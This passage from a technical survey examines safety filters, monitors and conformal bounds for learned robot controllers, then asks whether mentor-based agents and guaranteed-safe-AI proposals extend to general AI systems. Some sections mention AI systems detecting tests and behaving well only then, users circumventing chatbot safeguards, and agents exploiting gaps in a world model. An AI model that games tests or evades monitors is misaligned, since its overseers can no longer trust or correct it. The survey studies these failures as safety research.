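where $\ell$ is negative in known failure states, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. If $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the new value is negative, so the reachability analysis treats an unfamiliar step as a failure. The fallback policy therefore learns to stay away from such steps, and the robot doesn't have to wait for an alarm.

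Conformal prediction on whole recorded trajectories sets the threshold $\epsilon$. It guarantees few false alarms, meaning that for most new trajectories from the same source as the training data, only a small share of the steps will exceed $\epsilon$. The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar examples.

In one simulation the researchers could check every state against the true safe set. No training trajectory had entered the unsafe region.

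| Method | Safe states flagged as unsafe | Unsafe states accepted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe, calibrated threshold | 7% | 5% |
| UNISafe, threshold 0.3 higher | 2% | 57% |
| UNISafe, threshold 0.3 lower | 15% | 4% |
| Checks only whether the predicted latent looks familiar | 1% | 44% |

The last method misses so many unsafe states because the world model tends to predict familiar-looking outcomes even in strange situations. It is better to check whether the model can reliably predict what a given action does in a given state.

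On a harder simulated task, pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, 41% of unfiltered attempts failed. LatentSafe reduced this to 30% and UNISafe to 20%, but UNISafe also raised unfinished attempts from 1% to 8%. A variant that didn't separate uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to noise failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% of attempts unfinished. UNISafe's 20% failure rate is still far too high for a real hazard. UNISafe also reduced failures on a real arm playing Jenga, in a test that replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower.

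In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, UNISafe's warning score stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Its networks had all learned from driving on normal ground, so they all made the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions, and they assume that no unknown disturbances occur during operation.

### Monitoring the prediction error

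A monitor can avoid that weakness by comparing the world model's predictions with what happens. The simplest version raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. At 15 checks per second, a 1% false-alarm rate per check means nine false alarms a minute. Requiring three large errors in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm in 18 hours if errors were independent, but real errors tend to cluster, so the rate would be higher. This requirement also delays detection by two checks, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2.7 metres.

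Cao and Bansal use the errors to make the filter more cautious. At each step, their method does the following:

1. It measures the distance between the predicted latent and the one the encoder infers from the new observation.
2. It updates an error radius with adaptive conformal prediction, as SafeCARL does.
3. It searches within that radius of the next predicted latent for the lowest safety value.
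4. If that value is too low, the fallback policy acts.

The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time because there was still some distance to the obstacle.

The researchers also tested the filters on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs in all. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures, but LatentSafe and ACoFi, another adaptive filter, mostly did not. When observations arrived ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. UNISafe responded too little, probably because the late images still resembled its training data.

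The proven guarantee for this method is much weaker than these results. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\eta$ the step size of the adaptive update. The method also caps the radius, using calibration trajectories with tolerances $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$. If the new trajectory is exchangeable with those trajectories, then with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

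$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

The hardware settings were $\alpha=0.2$, $\eta=0.05$ and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}=\alpha_{\text{cal}}=0.25$. Over 100 steps, or 6.7 seconds, the bound allows misses on up to 62% of steps and holds with only 75% probability. Over an unlimited run, it still allows misses on up to 45% of steps.

The cap keeps the search away from latents that don't correspond to any real situation, but it requires the exchangeability assumption, which the adaptive update alone doesn't need. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own recovery actions can violate this assumption if the calibration trajectories contain no such actions. They also say the method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee.

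Extra caution has a drawback here too. In the globe and vase simulation, adding timing mismatches left more attempts unfinished, because the task policy hadn't learned how to continue after an intervention. An unfinished attempt is still less serious than a broken vase, because the robot can try again.

### Limiting missed hazards

Where engineers have examples of hazardous actions, they can calibrate a filter to directly limit the share of hazardous actions it allows. Mootz and colleagues give each proposed action a danger score and refuse it if the score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to the scores of recorded hazards. Limiting misses to 1% requires at least 99 recorded hazards. With exactly 99, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so one hazard with a low score can make the filter refuse a large share of safe actions.

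Like SafeCARL's bound, this one covers a single step, so the risk adds up over an episode. The calibration hazards must also be exchangeable with those the machine will meet, so calibrating on hazards recorded on dry roads doesn't bound the miss rate on ice.

A poor encoder doesn't weaken this bound, but it can make the filter block more safe actions. To measure this effect, Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. If 150 out of 1,000 safe transitions share a cell with a hazard, the overlap is 15%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must block at least those 150 to catch every recorded hazard. The filter they deploy can make finer distinctions, so the overlap isn't a strict lower limit on the share of safe transitions it must block.

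Of three designs tested on a visual navigation task with the same limit on misses, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap. Its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. Such an encoder can recover details that the world model's encoder discards, but not information missing from the observation itself.

### Updating the safe set

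Once a monitor has detected a lasting change, the machine can recalculate what is safe. Shih and colleagues do this for robots with an uncertain physical parameter, such as the mass of a load. Before operation, they train a safety policy that takes the parameter's value as an input. During operation, the program repeats four steps:

1. It lists the plausible values of the parameter, typically the current estimate plus or minus two standard deviations.
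2. It simulates the safety policy from the current state for each value and records how close the robot comes to danger.
3. If even the worst result leaves enough room, the learner may act. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.
4. It compares the actual movement with the prediction and updates the estimate of the parameter.

If the list of values is finite and includes the true one, the calculated safety margin is never larger than the best achievable margin over the simulated horizon. For a continuous parameter, the program tests only a sample of values, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge that this loses the guarantee. The rule also checks the current state, not the state that the learner's next action leads to, so the required margin must cover at least one arbitrary step.

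The table shows how often simulated robots avoided an obstacle over 100 steps from difficult starting positions when their true mass was up to 30% below the assumed mass.

| System | Fixed safe set | Updated safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-link arm with damping | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 85% | 95% |

From random starting positions, the robots rarely came close to danger and the two methods performed about equally well. Testing only those positions would have shown little benefit from updating. The three-link arm still collided in most of the difficult trials, probably because its learned safety policy wasn't good enough, which better knowledge of the load can't fix.

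Updating the safe set also makes a filter less conservative. A simulated car that kept its cautious initial set avoided an obstacle but missed its goal, while one that updated the set reached the goal.

Each update took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds for the systems in the table. That is fast enough for a new load but slow for a sudden change, since a car at 20 m/s travels 5 metres in 0.25 seconds. Shih and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

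### Tests for each assumption

| Assumption | Test before use | Test during use | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model error bound contains the true dynamics | Compare predictions with new recordings, including hard manoeuvres | Compare each prediction with the result | The error of an action nobody has tried, or a change that hasn't happened yet |
| The range of simulators includes the real machine | Replay real recordings in the simulators | Check whether real results fall within the simulators' spread | An effect that every simulator omits, until it occurs |
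| The demonstrations cover the states the machine will visit | Measure the gaps between recorded states | Score how unfamiliar each planned step is | Whether a familiar-looking state is safe |
| The observations contain every relevant hazard | Look for pairs of safe and hazardous cases with the same observation | Compare independent sensors | A hazard that no sensor registers |
| Delays stay within the allowance | Measure them with the computer under full load | Check time stamps | A delay that occurs before the time stamp |
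| Similar actions have similar results | Test near the points where contact begins | Watch for sudden jumps in the prediction error | Exactly where the next jump will occur |
| Other people behave as the model predicts | Test with people who can react to the learner | Compare their predicted and actual movements | How they will respond once they know the machine's habits |
| Calibration data resemble operation | Collect them with the filter switched on | Track the miss rate | Whether the next error will exceed its bound |
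| The fallback policy works | Try it from states near the edge of the safe set, with room to spare | Check that the margin changes as predicted after a takeover | Whether it works after a change that also affects the fallback |

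## Whether the assumptions extend to general-purpose AI systems

Distance and speed describe a car well enough for parking, and a few hundred recordings show how a good driver parks it. There is no such short list of variables for an AI agent that reads email, writes software and places orders for a company. Most situations it meets have never occurred in exactly the same form, so recordings can't cover them, and nobody has equations for how customers, colleagues and markets will respond.

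Researchers have proposed replacing recorded demonstrations with a mentor the agent can ask while it works, and replacing the dynamics model of one machine with a model of every effect that matters to safety.

### Why an agent that learns everything tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that explores enough to learn to act optimally in any computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. So even a very capable agent can't safely use this kind of exploration as a substitute for expert demonstrations and a dynamics model.

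An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1. Value means expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The definition does not require the agent to avoid traps, because both values are measured from the agent's present position, so an agent stuck in a trap where every policy earns nothing counts as optimal.

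The theorem's only premise about the true environment is the "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action has a value approaching 1, meaning that the agent can't secure near-maximal reward forever. If this holds, then for any event $E$, with probability 1 either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible. $E$ is accessible as long as some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a computable plan of fixed length would cause $E$ with probability greater than some fixed $\epsilon$.

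Let $E$ be the agent's destruction. The agent then either gets destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself has lost most of its power to act.

The proof resembles the two-environments argument, with an imagined paradise in place of the fatal action:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan in a recurring situation $n$ times and then never again.
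2. Another computable environment behaves identically up to that point, but pays maximal reward forever once the agent carries out the plan one more time.
3. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it would never find the paradise. It would keep falling short of the optimum there, which contradicts the assumption that it becomes optimal in every computable environment.
4. So the agent carries out every plan infinitely often. If a plan destroys it with probability at least $\epsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

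The same reasoning applies to any other accessible event, such as wiping a company's records.

The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster happens, and its conclusion depends on how broad the class of environments is. An agent that has to be optimal only in environments its designers consider realistic needn't test for paradise, but then the designers have supplied prior knowledge. An agent can also give up on optimality. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable.

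Their own agent, Mentee, has the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. It explores only by deferring to the mentor, who then chooses the action, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. But Mentee chooses its own actions by their expected reward, so it can still accept a small risk of disaster.

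### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the average with a worst case. Their agent starts with a countable set of world models, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$.
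2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value $Y$ over the models it kept.
3. It draws one world model at random from its beliefs about the world and one policy from its beliefs about the mentor, and calculates the value $X$ of following that policy in that world.
4. It defers to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$, where $Z$ is a random positive margin, or if $Y = 0$. Otherwise it acts on its own policy.

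Suppose an office agent is deciding whether to delete some old files and has four world models with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%. Only the last predicts that deletion would ruin the company and end all future reward. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent keeps the first three models, which total 97%, and ignores that prediction. With $\beta = 0.98$, it keeps all four, so deletion has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks.

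The main safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has never happened, as long as a program within the computing limits of the agent's world models could detect it. Nobody has to write that program or describe $E$ in advance. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here $\mu_E$ is a world model that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its prior probability. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish $\mu_E$ from the true environment, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The true environment is unlikely ever to lose most of its probability, so if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will probably always keep $\mu_E$ in its set, which gives causing $E$ a worst-case value of zero.

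When $w(\mu_E)$ is small, the bound guarantees a low failure probability only if $\beta$ is very close to 1. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, limiting the failure probability to 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action can raise the probability of the true model, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

A pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor rather than just copy it. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. In general, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

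These two results are asymptotic, so they don't limit how many times the agent asks the mentor for help in its first year. The theorems also assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The calculation is intractable unless the set of world models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a formal solution that practical systems might approximate, and an approximation would need its own safety proof.

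### Delegative reinforcement learning

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gets bounds for finite horizons by assuming a much simpler world. The agent has finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and it always observes the state. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor, which is Kosoy's term for the mentor. At each step the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor's action takes effect and the agent observes it.

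The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that enters a trap, meaning one that permanently lowers the achievable long-run reward.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

The agent periodically picks one of its remaining hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent delegates to the advisor if any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. An action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis must be free of traps, provided the true hypothesis is still among them. The agent could discard the true hypothesis, because it drops any whose probability falls below a threshold, and the bounds allow for this.

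With a discount factor $\gamma$, the effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Kosoy proves that the average loss per step relative to the best policy shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent may need ten times as many delegations, and its average loss falls to a tenth. This result is stronger than matching the mentor, because the agent approaches the best possible performance even if the advisor is usually mediocre.

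This result becomes less useful as the number of hypotheses grows. In Kosoy's worst-case bound, doubling the number of hypotheses requires a horizon at least 64 times as long to keep the same average loss. Covering the possible behaviours of a whole company would require far too many hypotheses for the bound to be useful.

### What the mentor has to do

The theorems assume that the mentor avoids disaster, not that the mentor can recognise it. Cohen and Hutter note that we might trust a mentor never to cause a complicated failure, simply because it is complicated, even if the mentor couldn't recognise it in someone else's plan. For example, a system administrator may never type a certain sequence of forty commands that corrupts a database, but might approve it if an agent proposed it.

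In most human oversight, the agent proposes an action and a person accepts or blocks it, so the person has to recognise a trap. In the theorems, the mentor chooses the action, which is safer but takes more of the mentor's time.

Even a mentor who chooses the actions needs to recognise some traps, because Kosoy's conditions apply in every state, including states the mentor would never have reached alone. If the agent hands over control halfway through a database repair, the administrator has to find a safe next step in an unfamiliar situation. The administrator is like a driver who takes over one metre before the stopping margin runs out, except that the administrator has no formula for the margin.

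The mentor also has to be available whenever the agent asks. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy takes one action per second and defers to a mentor on 1% of its actions. The copies then send ten requests per second. If a careful answer takes a minute, the company needs 600 mentors at work at all times. The copies could share what they learn to reduce the number of requests, but they would also share any mistake in their hypotheses.

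Developers can partly avoid this drawback by letting an agent explore in a closed test environment, where its mistakes should harm nobody. This relies on the model assumption that no action inside the test has an effect outside it, and developers have to check that assumption like any other. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

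### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend the other kind of prior knowledge, the model. They argue that testing alone can't give high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day, and a deceptive system could behave well only when it detects a test. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee instead. The argument has four premises:

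1. A *world model* covers every future effect of the system that matters to safety. Where it is uncertain, it allows for more than can really happen.
2. A *safety specification* says, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable and with what probability.
3. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or calculates a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.
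4. While the system operates, the real world stays within what the model allows.

If all four assumptions hold, the proof's safety guarantee applies to the real system. The argument has the same structure as the one for a safety filter around a car controlled by a learning algorithm, and neither requires anyone to understand how the AI system inside works.

| Component | Parking car | General-purpose assistant |
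|---|---|---|
| World model | Distance, speed and a limit on braking error | People, institutions, software and physical surroundings |
| Specification | Never reach the wall while moving | Never cause unacceptable harm |
| Verifier | A short calculation | A proof about a very large model |

Progress in AI helps the third premise more than the others. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people can let an untrusted AI system search for proofs and still trust the result. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training such a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world.

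The second premise is harder to satisfy. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and measurable substitutes tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can also depend on many facts about the person receiving it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models that a proof connects to the laws of physics rank higher still. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

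Learned models may become easier to verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. But a more accurate model doesn't by itself make a system safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey drawing on 163 works, warns that errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

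The fourth premise becomes harder to meet the longer the system runs, because the error grows with the horizon. An agent that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps in a year. Even if its model has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues' bound allows a failure probability of about 3% over the year.

### Can a model of people be both safe and useful?

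*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics. Dickson wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Hatfield-Dodds gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One objection, that the approach promises failure rates of zero, is mistaken. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm.

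The strongest objection is that people are hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be impossible, and propose *nondeterminism* instead. The model lists possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to prove safety for all of them. A commenter on the defence asks how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it.

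For example, suppose a self-driving car's model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it must not exceed 6 m/s when someone is standing 3 metres ahead, so it would have to drive very slowly on a crowded street. If the model instead assumes that pedestrians look before they cross, the car can drive faster, but the safety proof no longer covers a child who runs into the road after a ball.

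The choice is much worse for an assistant that writes messages, because a reader could respond to almost any message by doing something harmful. A set that contains every possible response would therefore block nearly every message. A smaller set assumes that readers won't respond in certain ways, and no proof supports that psychological claim. The assistant may also learn to write messages that provoke the responses the engineers left out, just as a planner finds the plans whose risk its model underestimates. Another comment on the defence calls it "risible" to claim that such sets can be both sound and useful.

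Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex to model:

- *The model can include its own uncertainty.* The guarantee then becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This is honest, but the result may be too weak to permit any useful action.
- *An AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous shows that accurate models are possible.* This is only partly convincing. A system needs to predict what its own plan depends on, which can be much less than all of the plan's side effects.
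- *Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.* This is correct, and it is a good reason to write the assumptions down. But writing down an assumption about human behaviour doesn't make it easier to verify.

Dalrymple and colleagues' best answer is to be selective. A system can combine strong models of its own engineering with weaker models of its social surroundings, and some useful guarantees hardly involve human behaviour. As examples, they suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't produce certain pathogens, and tools that translate programs from one language to another and prove that both versions do the same thing. For self-driving cars, they propose a full specification for modelled scenarios and a smaller core specification for everything else, with monitors that detect when the car leaves the modelled scenarios.

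Monitors would still be useful if we had a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor checks whether the model still holds. The comment that dismisses useful sets of human behaviours therefore goes too far in calling monitors pointless in that case. But a monitor's warning may come too late, because an assistant can't take back a message that someone has already acted on.

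### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has a £59 million programme to develop this approach, called *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. At first, ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

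The plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for proposals, with work to run through 2026 and 2027. On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it was cancelling the machine-learning part and moving the £18 million to better verification tools. General AI systems were improving so quickly that ARIA preferred to build tools for them to use instead of training specialised systems.

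ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It explained that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The new director, Nora Ammann, added in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

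These reasons concern whether people will actually deploy powerful systems behind the gatekeeper, which the four-part argument assumes without stating. They don't show a mathematical flaw in the proposal, but its proof offers no protection from systems deployed without the gatekeeper.

Results from physical applications are still preliminary. In one project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools. Ammann's open questions include how quickly the methods can expand from cybersecurity to other fields and whether the most advanced AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

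Software is a better place to start because the rules of a programming language can define exactly what each instruction does. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The world model must still specify what inputs the program receives and what an attacker can do, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

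ARIA now funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and explicit assumptions about attackers. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system.
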